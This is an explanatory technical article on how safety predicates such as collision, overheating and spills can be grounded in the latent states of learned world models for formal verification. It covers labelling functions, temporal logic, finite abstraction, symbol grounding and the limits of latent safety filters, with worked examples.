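# Grounding safety predicates in the latent states of learned world models

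## World models, finite abstractions and labels

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Engineers train it on recorded experience, often video from a robot or a simulator, and a planner can then use its predictions to compare courses of action before taking one. Formal verification, developed for hardware and software, proves that every possible behaviour of a system meets a written requirement. Some researchers now want such proofs for learned world models. However, a requirement such as "the robot never touches a wall" has no direct meaning in a world model, because the model computes with vectors in which no entry stands for a wall. A predicate is a property that is either true or false of the physical situation, such as touching a wall. Grounding a safety predicate in a world model means giving a rule that decides from the model's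 internal vector whether the predicate holds, along with some reason to believe the rule.

### From an observation to a latent state

An encoder E maps an observation o, such as a camera image, to a latent state z = E(o), a vector that later computations use in place of the observation. A transition model takes z and an action a and predicts the next latent state, ẑ′. A planner can feed ẑ′ back in with another action to predict the following state, and can repeat this many times without a new observation. Some world models also have a decoder, which maps a latent state back to an image or to physical quantities such as positions.

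Dreamer is a well-known family of world models that train with a decoder. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe its third generation, DreamerV3, which they ran on more than 150 tasks with one configuration. A single image rarely settles the situation (a still frame does not show speed), so DreamerV3 carries a second vector h that accumulates the past. Slightly simplified, at time step t:

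- h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), the running record of the past
- z_t ~ E(h_t, o_t), the encoder
- ẑ_t ~ g(h_t), the prediction of z_t without the new image
- ô_t ~ D(h_t, z_t), the decoder's reconstruction of the image

The latent state to be labelled here is the pair (h_t, z_t). The sign ~ means that the network draws a sample, so the same image can yield different latent states on two runs. It can also yield different latent states after different histories.

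A reconstruction loss penalises the decoder for failing to reproduce the input image, which forces the latent state to carry information about that image. Two further losses pull the prediction ẑ_t and the encoding z_t together. Prediction would be trivially easy if the latent states carried almost no information about the input, so Hafner and colleagues switch these two losses off whenever they fall below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits).

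*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains its world model without reconstruction. Its encoder is DINOv2, an existing image network that is kept frozen and turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch. The transition model learns to minimise ‖ẑ_{t+1} − E(o_{t+1})‖², the squared distance between the predicted features and the features of the next real image. A separately trained decoder lets people view the predictions, but performance got worse when the decoder's loss also trained the predictor. The planner searches for actions whose predicted final latent state lies close to the encoding of a goal image, so DINO-WM can plan towards a goal that nobody has written down as a predicate. Goal images are poorly suited to expressing prohibitions, though, because a rule such as "never touch a wall" excludes countless images.

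DINO-WM is closely related to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which *MA-JEPA* (2026) defines as models that predict the embedding of a target from a related context, instead of reconstructing the target itself as older models do. Many JEPAs train the encoder along with the predictor, which can cause the representation to collapse. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) notes that training on latent prediction losses alone allows a constant representation. Every observation then maps to the same vector, so every prediction is perfect but no predicate can be recovered from the latent state. Practical methods prevent this by adding a regularisation term or an asymmetry in the architecture.

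Omitting the decoder can make planning faster. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that latent-space planning with the joint-embedding model V-JEPA 2-AC takes about 16 seconds per action, against about 4 minutes for planning by generating pixels. Reconstruction can also make latent states sensitive to detail irrelevant to the task. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) raises this concern and matches Dreamer's performance on the game benchmark Crafter with no reconstruction objective. Models with and without decoders can be built in similar ways. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaces DreamerV3's reconstruction objective with one that needs no decoder and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Without a decoder, however, the user loses a readable output. The survey describes the latent vectors as "opaque to non-learning downstream consumers", which include verification algorithms.

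### Labels and temporal logic

Verification starts from a different sort of model, the labelled transition system. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, a tuple (S, A, →, I, AP, L). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, → is the set of possible moves (s, a, s′), and I is the set of initial states. AP is a set of atomic propositions, symbols that each stand for one predicate. The labelling function L: S → 2^AP maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there. If AP = {collision, goal}, L gives each state one of four labels: the empty set, {collision}, {goal} or {collision, goal}.

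In one example, a robot moves through an office building, with one proposition for each room and one for "the conference room is busy". The robot's sequence of states gives a sequence of labels, such as {storage room, busy}, {office 1, busy}, {office 2, busy}. This sequence of labels is enough to determine whether the robot stayed out of the conference room while people were using it.

The usual model for uncertain outcomes is a labelled Markov decision process. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as (S, A, P, s_init, Λ, L), where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, Λ is the set of atomic propositions, and L is the labelling function, as before. Once a policy fixes the action in each state, the process becomes a Markov chain.

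Requirements on runs of labels are commonly formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- □φ, "always φ": φ holds now and at every later step. "Never collide" is □¬collision.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ holds now or at some later step. "Eventually reach the goal" is ◇goal.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it. "Reach the goal without colliding on the way" is ¬collision U goal.

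"Until" is the basic operator of the three, since ◇φ abbreviates true U φ and □φ abbreviates ¬◇¬φ. The choice between formulas matters because a robot that never moves can satisfy □¬collision. The formula ¬collision U goal requires the robot to reach the goal but permits a crash afterwards, while □¬collision ∧ ◇goal requires it to reach the goal and forbids a crash at any time.

On a Markov chain, a run satisfies the formula with some probability, and a query can set a threshold for that probability. For example, P≥0.95 [¬collision U goal] holds if the probability of reaching the goal without a collision is at least 0.95. Suppose a chain has three states: corridor, goal and crash. From the corridor, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.20 at each step, hits a wall with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays in the corridor. The goal and the crash are both final. The probability of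 reaching the goal without a collision is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 0.952, so the property holds.

### What a model checker takes in and returns

A model checker is an algorithm that takes a finite model, with its labelling function, and a formula. For a transition system, it either confirms that every run satisfies the formula or returns a counterexample, a run that violates it. For a Markov decision process, tools such as PRISM and Storm return a probability, or a yes or no answer on whether that probability meets a threshold. The transition probabilities are part of the input, and Xuan and colleagues point out that the method is of limited use when they are unknown.

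The checker first translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads labels one at a time and records how far the requirement has progressed. It then explores pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of a model state s and an automaton state q. In the construction that Xuan and colleagues use, the automaton moves from q to δ(q, L(s)), where δ is its transition rule, so its move depends on s only through the label L(s). If the crash state of the three-state chain is missing the label "collision", the checker will report that the robot avoids collisions with probability 1, even though the transitions are all correct and the true figure is about 0.952. An unsafe state with a safe label is called a false safe, and a safe state with an unsafe label is called a false alarm.

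The checker needs finitely many states, but a latent space has infinitely many points. Finite abstraction divides the space into regions, or cells, and treats each cell as one state. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) sets out when such a model is conservative. The cells must cover every state of the real system, and the initial cells must cover every initial state. For every point in a cell, the abstraction must also have a transition from that cell to any cell the point can reach in one step. If the formula is also translated conservatively to the cells, any property verified on the abstraction holds for the real system. A failed check may be an artefact, because the over-approximation allows transitions that cannot happen in the real system, and several of these in a row can form a spurious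 counterexample.

Because of this caution, the checker can fail to certify many safe cells even when the meaning of every state variable is known. One of their case studies is a unicycle, a vehicle with position (y₁, y₂) and heading θ, which must stay in bounds and more than 5 units from the centre of an obstacle until it comes within 8 units of a goal. With 60 cells along each of the three dimensions, the checker certified between 22 and 27 per cent of the safe cells, depending on how the transitions had been computed. Ruling out runs in which the vehicle stays in one cell forever raised the best figure to 63 per cent.

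### Coordinates without names

For the unicycle, a designer can write the collision rule by hand because the state includes position. The obstacle's centre is at (25, 25), so a state is clear of it when √((y₁ − 25)² + (y₂ − 25)²) > 5. A single coordinate of a latent state, however, may vary with the distance to the obstacle, the lighting and the colour of the floor all at once, so no one can write an inequality over it and know which physical situations satisfy it. L must therefore be learned from examples or computed in some other way.

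A simulator exposes named state variables alongside the image, so labels can be defined directly on those variables. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees* (2021) learns discrete latent models for verification but takes as given labelling functions written by hand over the environment's state variables. For the Lunar Lander task, the function follows a heuristic in the simulator's code. A robot with only a camera can't use such functions because it has no access to the variables they require.

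Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, compute the labels instead. Theirs is probably the most complete worked example of getting from a physical state to a verdict through a latent space. They start with unsafe regions and a goal region specified in physical variables. They sample points from each unsafe region, encode them, take the convex hull of the results and enlarge it until, with high confidence, it contains the encoding of the whole region. For the goal, they keep only the latent points that no reachable state outside the goal can map to. They treat the two differently because the dangerous mistake is to apply the "goal" label too widely or the "unsafe" label too narrowly. They then draw the cells so that none crosses a boundary of these latent regions, and the check sorts the cells into "satisfies", "can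 never satisfy" and "unknown".

In their largest test, a robot steered by a neural network had to avoid obstacles using 24 range readings and the direction of the goal. They compressed the 26-dimensional system to two latent dimensions and certified about 48 per cent of the latent volume, with a confidence of at least 99.99 per cent. The method requires a fully observable state, regions that are convex sets in variables that already have names, and an encoder that is a convex function, which, as they acknowledge, limits what it can represent. A camera-fed encoder like DINOv2 meets none of these conditions as it stands.

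### The chain from physical state to label

A label on a cell is the end of a chain:

physical state x → observation o → latent state z → cell c → label L(c)

Each arrow can introduce its own error. An example is a warehouse robot with a forward camera and the predicate "the robot touches an obstacle".

At the first arrow, the sensor may miss the relevant fact. The robot can record the same image with a pallet against its rear bumper as it would in an empty aisle, so a collision and a non-collision produce the same o. No encoder can distinguish them from that image alone, though a model with memory, such as DreamerV3, might if an earlier frame showed the pallet. Reed and colleagues rule out this error by assuming that the state is fully observable.

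The encoder can then map different images to the same latent state. The set of physical states that share one latent state is called a fiber. If a fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state, any label for that latent state is wrong for one of them. The collapsed JEPA is the extreme case, with every state in a single fiber.

The chain describes a single moment, so it leaves out prediction error. Along an imagined run, most latent states are outputs of the transition model rather than encodings of images. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse agent that finds a rarely visited shortcut. The world model predicts that the route is safe, but forklifts absent from the training data use it. The safety verdict could therefore be wrong even if the labelling rule were faultless. Delgrange sees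 measuring this gap between model and environment as unfinished work, since current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution. A bound on transition error alone would also not cover errors in the labels, as the three-state chain showed.

Grouping latent states into cells can put safe and unsafe states in the same cell. No single label is correct for every state in a mixed cell, so the builder has to choose between labelling some unsafe states safe and labelling some safe states unsafe.

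The last arrow is the labelling rule, which may be a trained detector with its own false safes and false alarms. Even a detector that agrees with every example in its training set can be wrong if the people who labelled the examples interpreted the requirement differently from its author. Philosophers and AI researchers call the general difficulty symbol grounding. Before anyone trains a detector, for example, a person has to decide whether a bumper that brushes a plastic strip curtain has "touched an obstacle".

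## Saying what the predicate means and where its labels come from

Deciding cases like the strip curtain in advance requires an operational definition, with a measurement, a threshold and a rule for applying them that is precise enough for two people to give the same recording the same label. The concern "do not overheat the wax" becomes a predicate when someone specifies what temperature is too hot, how much of the wax has to reach it, and which instrument measures it.

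### Two definitions from a robot kitchen

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) defines "overheated" and "spilled" for robot-arm tasks. In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must not let the wax go above 72°C. A wrist-mounted infrared camera covers 57 to 77°C, and a frame counts as overheated when the average pixel intensity over the wax exceeds 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C, three-quarters of the way up the camera's range. A program applies this rule, so nobody has to label the frames by hand.

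The average can hide a hot patch. Suppose a quarter of the wax is at 100°C and the rest is at 69°C. If anything above 77°C reads as 1, the average intensity is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, and the frame counts as safe. The true average temperature is nearly 77°C, so the label is wrong even about the average. Using the hottest pixel instead would catch the patch, but then one faulty pixel could make a safe frame look unsafe. The definition also ignores time, so wax that touches 73°C for a moment counts as overheated, while wax that sits at 71°C for an hour does not. Whether these problems matter depends on why the wax needed to stay cool, which the definition doesn't include.

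In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. A spill means that more than five grains are visible outside the bottle in the ordinary colour image, so grains that fall out of the camera's view don't count. This tolerance is sensible for rice but would be a poor one for a corrosive powder. The label changes only when the sixth grain is in view, after the spill has already happened. To prevent spills, a planner has to predict the label before any grains are visible outside the bottle.

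Kim and colleagues chose the rice rule so that the colour camera could identify every failure once it occurred. The labels are clean because the predicate is about the image. A grain hidden behind the bottle therefore falls outside the definition instead of counting as a labelling error, and no accuracy figure computed from these labels will reflect it.

### Simulators and extra sensors

A simulator can report every variable it keeps, so its labels contain no measurement noise, but they can still be wrong where the simulator has no variable for the relevant fact. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) checks household agents driven by large language models against temporal-logic formulas in two simulators, VirtualHome and AI2-THOR. It assumes that the simulator provides the labelling function, and it restricts its formulas to propositions the simulators can faithfully support. This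 excludes rules about heat exposure or deformable objects, which need finer physics, and rules with deadlines, which need accurate timing.

The restriction changes what the remaining rules can express. One template requires that a dangerous appliance, once on, is eventually off: □(on → ◇off). An oven left on for three days and then switched off satisfies it. Zhan and colleagues give a version with a ten-minute limit, but only for simulators that can schedule events in real time. Another rule forbids opening an oven that is on unless the oven mitts are "occupied", so an agent could switch the oven off and immediately open it with bare hands while it is still hot. The simulator labels "on", "off" and "open" correctly in both cases, so neither problem is a labelling error.

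Distances need a cut-off as well. In the rule that a lit candle must not be close to anything flammable, "close" means within 0.5 metres. A candle 0.6 metres from a curtain is safe by this definition, however strong the draught.

An extra sensor measures the physical world directly, and engineers may need it only while collecting training data. The infrared camera, for example, can supply labels for a robot that will later work with a colour camera alone. Errors can come from the sensor itself, through problems such as limited range and poor calibration, or from the program that turns its readings into labels. In the wax example, that program has to find the wax in the image. Including some of the hotplate raises the average and turns safe frames into false alarms, while including a cool rim of the pan lowers the average and turns some overheated frames into false safes. The infrared and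 colour frames also have to match in time, or the label describes a slightly different moment from its image.

### People

Human annotation records a person's judgement of a recording or an object. It can cover properties that no sensor measures, but it depends on how the annotator reads the definition. SENTINEL uses it to build a database of hazards, in which each category of object has tags such as "dangerous appliance", "liquid" or "sophisticated electronics". One expert assigned the tags and another checked them. Four experts then wrote general rules over the tags, which a program fills in with the objects in each scene. If both experts overlook a hazard, the object lacks the relevant tag, so the program generates no rule for it and the checker reports no violation. Having a second expert review the first one's tags will catch slips, but it doesn't measure how often two people working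 independently would disagree.

When unsafe frames are rare, even a small rate of human error can make most of the "unsafe" labels wrong. Suppose 10,000 frames contain 100 unsafe ones, and annotators miss 10 per cent of the unsafe frames and wrongly flag 2 per cent of the safe ones. They label 90 unsafe frames correctly and mislabel 0.02 × 9,900 = 198 safe frames as unsafe. Of the 288 frames labelled unsafe, about 69 per cent are actually safe. A perfect detector tested against these labels would appear to miss about 69 per cent of unsafe frames. It therefore makes sense for annotators to recheck the frames labelled unsafe, along with a sample of the rest, before anyone uses the labels to judge a detector.

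### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can label an image when given only the name of a predicate. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, also use one to invent the predicates. Their method, pix2pred, starts from a handful of demonstrations, each a sequence of images with the names of the objects and of the skills used between images. It works as follows:

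- The model proposes statements about named objects, such as "the patty is on the grill", along with synonyms and antonyms.
- A program discards statements about objects that are not in the demonstration. It turns the rest into general predicates by replacing each object with a variable, so that "the apple is on the coffee table" becomes "movable object m is on table t".
- The vision-language model labels every predicate in every image as true, false or unknown. Unknown counts as false.
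- A search then adds one predicate at a time, choosing whichever most improves a score for planning, and stops when the improvement becomes small.

The search is necessary because the vision-language model usually proposes more than 100 predicates, many of them redundant or inconsistently labelled. When Athalye and colleagues skipped it, the method failed entirely. With it, a Boston Dynamics Spot robot got a correct plan in all 15 trials of a table-clearing task and in 10 of 15 trials of a juice-making task. The symbolic model was correct in every trial, and they traced every real-world failure to a predicate that the vision-language model had labelled incorrectly. These trials used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may well do better.

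The method's rule that unknown counts as false needs scrutiny before it is used for safety, because the wording of the predicate determines which kind of error a missing observation causes. If the predicate is "liquid has spilled" and the view is blocked, the label becomes "no spill", which is a false safe. If the predicate is "the floor is dry", the same blocked view gives a false alarm. It is probably safest to keep "unknown" as a third value and have the checker treat it as unsafe.

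The labels for one image can also depend on the labels for the previous image. After the first image, each prompt includes the model's previous answers and the skill just executed, and asks what changes to expect before asking what changed. Athalye and colleagues found that comparing two scenes this way made labels much more accurate. The model sometimes reasoned from a wrong earlier value, so they added a double-check to the training stage. Naming the skill could also make safety labels wrong, because a model told that the robot has just executed "place the cup" may report a placed cup when the cup has tipped over.

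The search also does not look for hazards. The demonstrations contain only successful executions, so "spilled" would be false in every image and would not improve the planning score. Even with some failures in the data, pix2pred discards any learned effect that covers less than 5 per cent of a skill's recorded uses, because such effects are usually labelling noise. It would therefore discard a spill that happened once in 30 uses. A safety engineer has to add predicates for hazards by hand and collect examples of them.

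Asking a model whether something is unsafe, without defining "unsafe", seems to work badly. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whole trajectories of household agents. It labelled 95 per cent of the safe trajectories correctly but missed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe ones. Misses included cases where it blamed the wrong part of the trajectory. Judging a whole trajectory is harder than judging a single predicate, such as whether a candle is lit, so this result is weak evidence of error rates on single predicates.

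### The symbol grounding problem

All four sources of labels depend on people who already know what "spilled" or "lit" means. Philosophers have asked whether a machine could have such meanings without borrowing them from people. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defines a symbol system as a set of tokens manipulated by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. A model checker fits this description well, since changing "collision" to "p7" in both the formula and the labels would not change its verdict.

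Harnad asks how the symbols in such a system could have a meaning of their own, rather than one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition consists of more Chinese characters, so the learner goes from one meaningless string to another without end. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out what the characters mean, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language this way could not.

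Harnad attributes the standard reply to Jerry Fodor, among others: the symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answers that this assumes the hard part is already done. He thinks that picking out the objects and situations a symbol refers to is almost the whole problem of cognition, and that attaching a camera does not solve it.

His own proposal starts from two abilities, discrimination (telling whether two inputs are the same and how much they differ) and identification (deciding whether an input belongs to a category, such as "horse"). He suggests that an internal copy of the sensory input is enough for discrimination. It isn't enough for identification, because such copies are too numerous and blend into one another. Identification requires a detector, usually learned, that keeps only the features that reliably separate members of the category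 from anything they could be confused with. The names of these categories then serve as elementary symbols, from which a system can build descriptions of other things.

*Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Taddeo and Floridi, 2005) reviews eight proposed solutions against the "zero semantical commitment condition", which forbids a solution from building meanings in beforehand or taking them from someone who already has them. It concludes that all eight violate the condition and that the problem remains open. Taddeo and Floridi later offered their own solution, which critics say fails the same test.

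A labelling function fails that test too, but this doesn't matter because the proof is for people, and the meaning of "collision" can stay in their heads. Engineers supply that meaning by writing a definition and providing labelled examples. The labelling function must still solve identification, which means attaching "collision" to the states that fit the definition and to no others. Latent states help with discrimination at best. The distance between two of them, which DINO-WM uses to plan towards a goal image, measures how similar they are but doesn't set a boundary between safe and unsafe.

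In Harnad's account of identification, the features that identify a category depend on which alternatives it could be confused with. A detector that learned to tell spilled rice from a clean plate may fail on a plate with a speckled glaze, even though the definition of a spill has not changed.

### The specification problem

Even if the labelling function is perfect, the definition behind it could still be wrong, and a proof will not reveal this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification does the same for which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof certificate, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

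In this scheme the labelling function links the specification to the world model, and the verifier does not check it. If "overheated" means an average above 72°C, a system can have a valid certificate and still scorch a patch. The natural objection to the whole programme is that harm has too many forms for anyone to list in advance. This objection is weaker for a narrow system, such as an arm that only heats wax, because its designers can study how that one task goes wrong. It looks strong for a general household robot, and adding formulas only partly answers it.

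Even turning an agreed English rule into a formula goes wrong fairly often. Zhan and colleagues gave language models safety rules in natural language and automatically checked whether the resulting formulas were logically equivalent to ones written by experts. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced an equivalent formula in about 85 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 in about 71 per cent. GPT-5 was right on 99 per cent of rules about the order of events but only 37 per cent of rules that forbid a state. Conditional prohibitions, such as "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", were harder than unconditional ones. The check needs an expert's formula to compare against, and it treats "nearby" as a symbol with no defined distance, so people could agree on every formula and still disagree about whether half a metre counts as nearby.

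### Misjudging the predicate and missing the harm

An unsafe situation can thus escape notice in two ways: the detector misjudges the predicate, or the predicate is false although harm occurs. Write H for "harm occurs", P for "the predicate is true" and D for "the detector reports the predicate". Whenever harm occurs and the detector is silent, P is either false or true, so:

Pr(H and not D) ≤ Pr(H and not P) + Pr(P and not D)

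The last term is the detector's false-safe rate over all cases, which engineers can estimate by comparing the detector with held-out labels. That comparison does not measure Pr(H and not P), because the labels record P rather than H. If 2 per cent of runs scorch the wax without the average passing 72°C, and the detector misses an overheated average in another 0.1 per cent, the bound is 2.1 per cent, and a perfect detector would lower it only to 2 per cent.

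Kim and colleagues built a simulated vehicle that illustrates the difference. The vehicle warms up inside a hot region and becomes unsafe when its heat, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.8. In colour images, it looks burnt only after it leaves the region. They labelled the data by true heat, so the predicate matched the harm. But the controller trained on colour images alone learned to stay inside the hot region, where the vehicle overheated without looking burnt. The detector had failed to detect the predicate, and a test against the heat labels revealed the failure. If they had defined "overheated" as "looks burnt", the detector could have scored perfectly on its test while the vehicle behaved the same way.

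Detecting that a predicate misses the harm requires evidence from outside the labels. In one SENTINEL case, an agent planned to pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. The plan looked safe as a sequence of symbols, but the held bottle and the cabinet collided when the simulator executed it. Swapping the two steps might not have helped, since the open door could have blocked the way to the bottle. More labelled examples of the existing propositions would not have exposed the problem. For the wax, the equivalent check is to inspect pans from runs that the infrared rule classified as safe, and to rewrite the rule if some are scorched.

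## What an encoder's losses do to any safety label

Even if a predicate's definition is sound and every training label is correct, a detector that reads latent states will still make mistakes if the encoder has discarded the fact on which the label depends. Training the detector further can't remove those mistakes. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues built two safety filters, programs that override a robot's planned action when they predict a violation. One used only colour images, and the other also used infrared. Across 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter let the wax overheat 85 per cent of the time.

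### One answer per fiber

Let g be the sensor, which turns a physical state x into an observation, and let Φ(x) = E(g(x)) be the resulting latent state. In this notation, the fiber of z (the physical states that share it) is:

Φ⁻¹(z) = {x : Φ(x) = z}

A detector that reads only z computes some function d(z). If x and x′ are in the same fiber, then Φ(x) = Φ(x′), so d(Φ(x)) = d(Φ(x′)) and the detector gives both states the same answer. It is therefore wrong about at least one state in every mixed fiber, which contains both safe and unsafe states, regardless of the detector's size or how much data it was trained on. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove this for any function of the latent state and a proposed action, which includes classifiers, safety scores computed on predicted latent states, and monitors of the world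 model's prediction error.

The same proof separates the information lost by the sensor from the information lost by the encoder. Two physical states that give the same observation must also share a latent state, so each fiber of Φ is a union of fibers of g. A second encoder on the same camera can recover facts that the first one discarded, but not facts that never reached the image, such as the presence of the pallet against the warehouse robot's rear bumper.

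The detector can avoid a false safe on a mixed fiber by calling the whole fiber unsafe and accepting false alarms on its safe members. Whether those false alarms are acceptable depends on how much safety varies within the fiber, which a yes-or-no predicate can't express. The rest of the analysis therefore uses a real-valued margin function h, which is negative on unsafe states and whose magnitude indicates how far a state is from the boundary.

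### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, study a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, and an action u:

- ẋ₁ = u + c·x₂
- ẋ₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

A dot means the rate of change over time. The encoder keeps x₁ and discards x₂, so z = x₁. Safety depends on both variables through h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂, with ℓ > 0. For example, x₁ could be the position of a robot arm and x₂ the temperature of a motor that has no thermometer.

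Take c = 0, so that x₂ never affects x₁, and a = −1, so that x₂ grows by itself. Let ℓ = 0.5, and let the controller do nothing (u = 0). Now compare two runs that both start at x₁ = 0:

- In the first run, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, so h = 1 for ever.
- In the second run, x₂ starts at 0.1 and equals 0.1·eᵗ at time t, so h = 1 − 0.05·eᵗ. This falls below zero at about t = 3 and reaches about −6.4 at t = 5.

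In both runs, z and u are zero throughout. The latent model ż = u predicts both runs perfectly, so a monitor of prediction error has no error to detect. Any monitor that uses only past latent states and actions, however long its memory, must give the same output in both runs, so it either misses the failure or raises a false alarm in the safe run.

Nor can a proof guarantee safety here. Mootz and colleagues define a certificate as a function B of the latent state for which B(Φ(x)) ≤ h(x) at every state x the system can reach, so the physical state is safe whenever B(z) ≥ 0. But B has only one value per fiber, and that value can't exceed h at any state in the fiber. In this example h is unbounded below on the fiber over z = 0, so no certificate exists. The obvious candidate, B(z) = 1 − z, passes the usual test on the latent model, but it equals 1 everywhere on that fiber, even where h is negative.

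The same failure can occur in a standard control problem, in which a cart moves along a track to balance a pole. Mootz and colleagues simulated it with an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity but discards the cart's position and velocity. The cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of the track. In two runs the pole started at the same angle, but the cart started at rest in the centre in one and 1.5 metres off centre and moving in the other. The latent histories were identical, yet the carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

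### What each condition contributes

The impossibility result assumes that the hidden variable is invisible in the motion of the latent state, that it is unstable, and that the harm it does is unbounded. Removing any one of these conditions changes the outcome.

If c is not zero, x₂ affects how z moves, and a monitor can compute x₂ = (ż − u)/c. This requires a history of latent states, so a detector that reads a single latent state still can't recover x₂. The estimate is also sensitive to measurement error when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in ż shifts the estimate of x₂ by 2. In real encoders, discarded variables probably still have a small effect on how the latent state moves, and Mootz and colleagues leave open how quickly recovery becomes impractical as that effect shrinks.

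If a is positive, x₂ decays towards a value determined by x₁. As long as x₁ stays bounded, so does x₂, and each fiber contains only a limited range of reachable states.

The third condition is the least obvious. Keep x₂ invisible and unstable, but change the margin function to h = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·tanh(x₂). The function tanh never exceeds 1, so however large x₂ becomes, it can lower h by at most ℓ. A certificate now exists:

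B(z) = (1 − z) − ℓ

The certificate is conservative because it uses the worst-case x₂ everywhere. With ℓ = 0.5, it certifies only latent states with z ≤ 0.5. A state with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0 is safe, since h = 0.2, but the certificate's value there is −0.3, so it isn't certified. A monitor still can't distinguish a harmful x₂ from a harmless one. The certificate works without that information because the designer knows how harmful x₂ can be at worst.

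### The fiber defect

When a limit on the hidden harm exists, it can be measured. Choose one reachable reference state x_z in each fiber. The fiber defect is the largest drop in safety from the reference state to any other reachable state in the fiber:

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)], over all reachable x with Φ(x) = z

The supremum (sup) is the maximum, or the limit the values approach if they never reach one. States safer than the reference don't count, because they do no harm. If h is constant on a fiber, D is zero there even though the encoder has merged many states.

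The bound on true safety then takes two steps. Suppose the designer has calibrated the latent barrier B, which means that B(z) ≤ h(x_z) at each reference state. For any reachable x in the fiber over z:

- h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z), by the definition of D
- h(x_z) ≥ B(z), by calibration

Hence h(x) ≥ B(z) − D(z), which means true safety is at least the barrier value minus the defect. This bound fails without calibration, which is not automatic.

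Mootz and colleagues work an example with the two-variable system, using b = 1, ℓ = 0.5, c = 0 and u = 0. The visible variable stays at 0.5, and so does the barrier 1 − z. The hidden variable starts between −0.5 and 0.8. With a = 0.8, it moves towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds its highest starting value, 0.8. Taking x₂ = 0 as the reference, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The run that starts at x₂ = 0.8 reaches this lower bound at its start.

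For smaller values of a, the hidden variable settles at a higher level. The other rows of this table follow from the same formulas:

| a | Highest level of x₂ | Defect D | Barrier | Floor on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

The barrier column never changes, so someone watching only the latent state would see no difference between the first row and the last.

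The defect D is informative only if h is graded. If h is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, D equals 1 whenever any fiber is mixed, so it can't show that one encoder is better than another. In *Measuring the Conservatism*, Mootz and colleagues therefore replace the defect with a count called the overlap, which the next section covers.

### A separate margin for model error

The fiber defect concerns a single moment, but a proof about the future must also allow for errors in the latent transition model. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard allowance. It uses a barrier function B, and a controller keeps dB/dt ≥ −αB for some positive rate α. As B approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero, so B never becomes negative.

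That argument holds for the latent model. In the physical system, the latent state may move differently from the model's prediction, by at most γ. If B changes by at most L per unit of distance in latent space, the error can lower dB/dt by at most L·γ:

dB/dt ≥ −αB − L·γ

When B falls to −L·γ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so B cannot fall further. The margin for model error is therefore L·γ/α.

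Lutkus and colleagues illustrate it with two simulated vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. Their hand-written encoder reduces six variables to three: the vehicles' relative position (two numbers) and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance pushes the vehicles together at a speed of up to γ = 1. With L = 1 and α = 2 the margin is 0.5, so they set the barrier at a distance of 5. The controlled vehicle reached its goal without breaking the 4.5 limit, even when the disturbance always pushed in the worst direction. The fiber defect is zero because the distance between the vehicles depends only on the three variables the encoder keeps.

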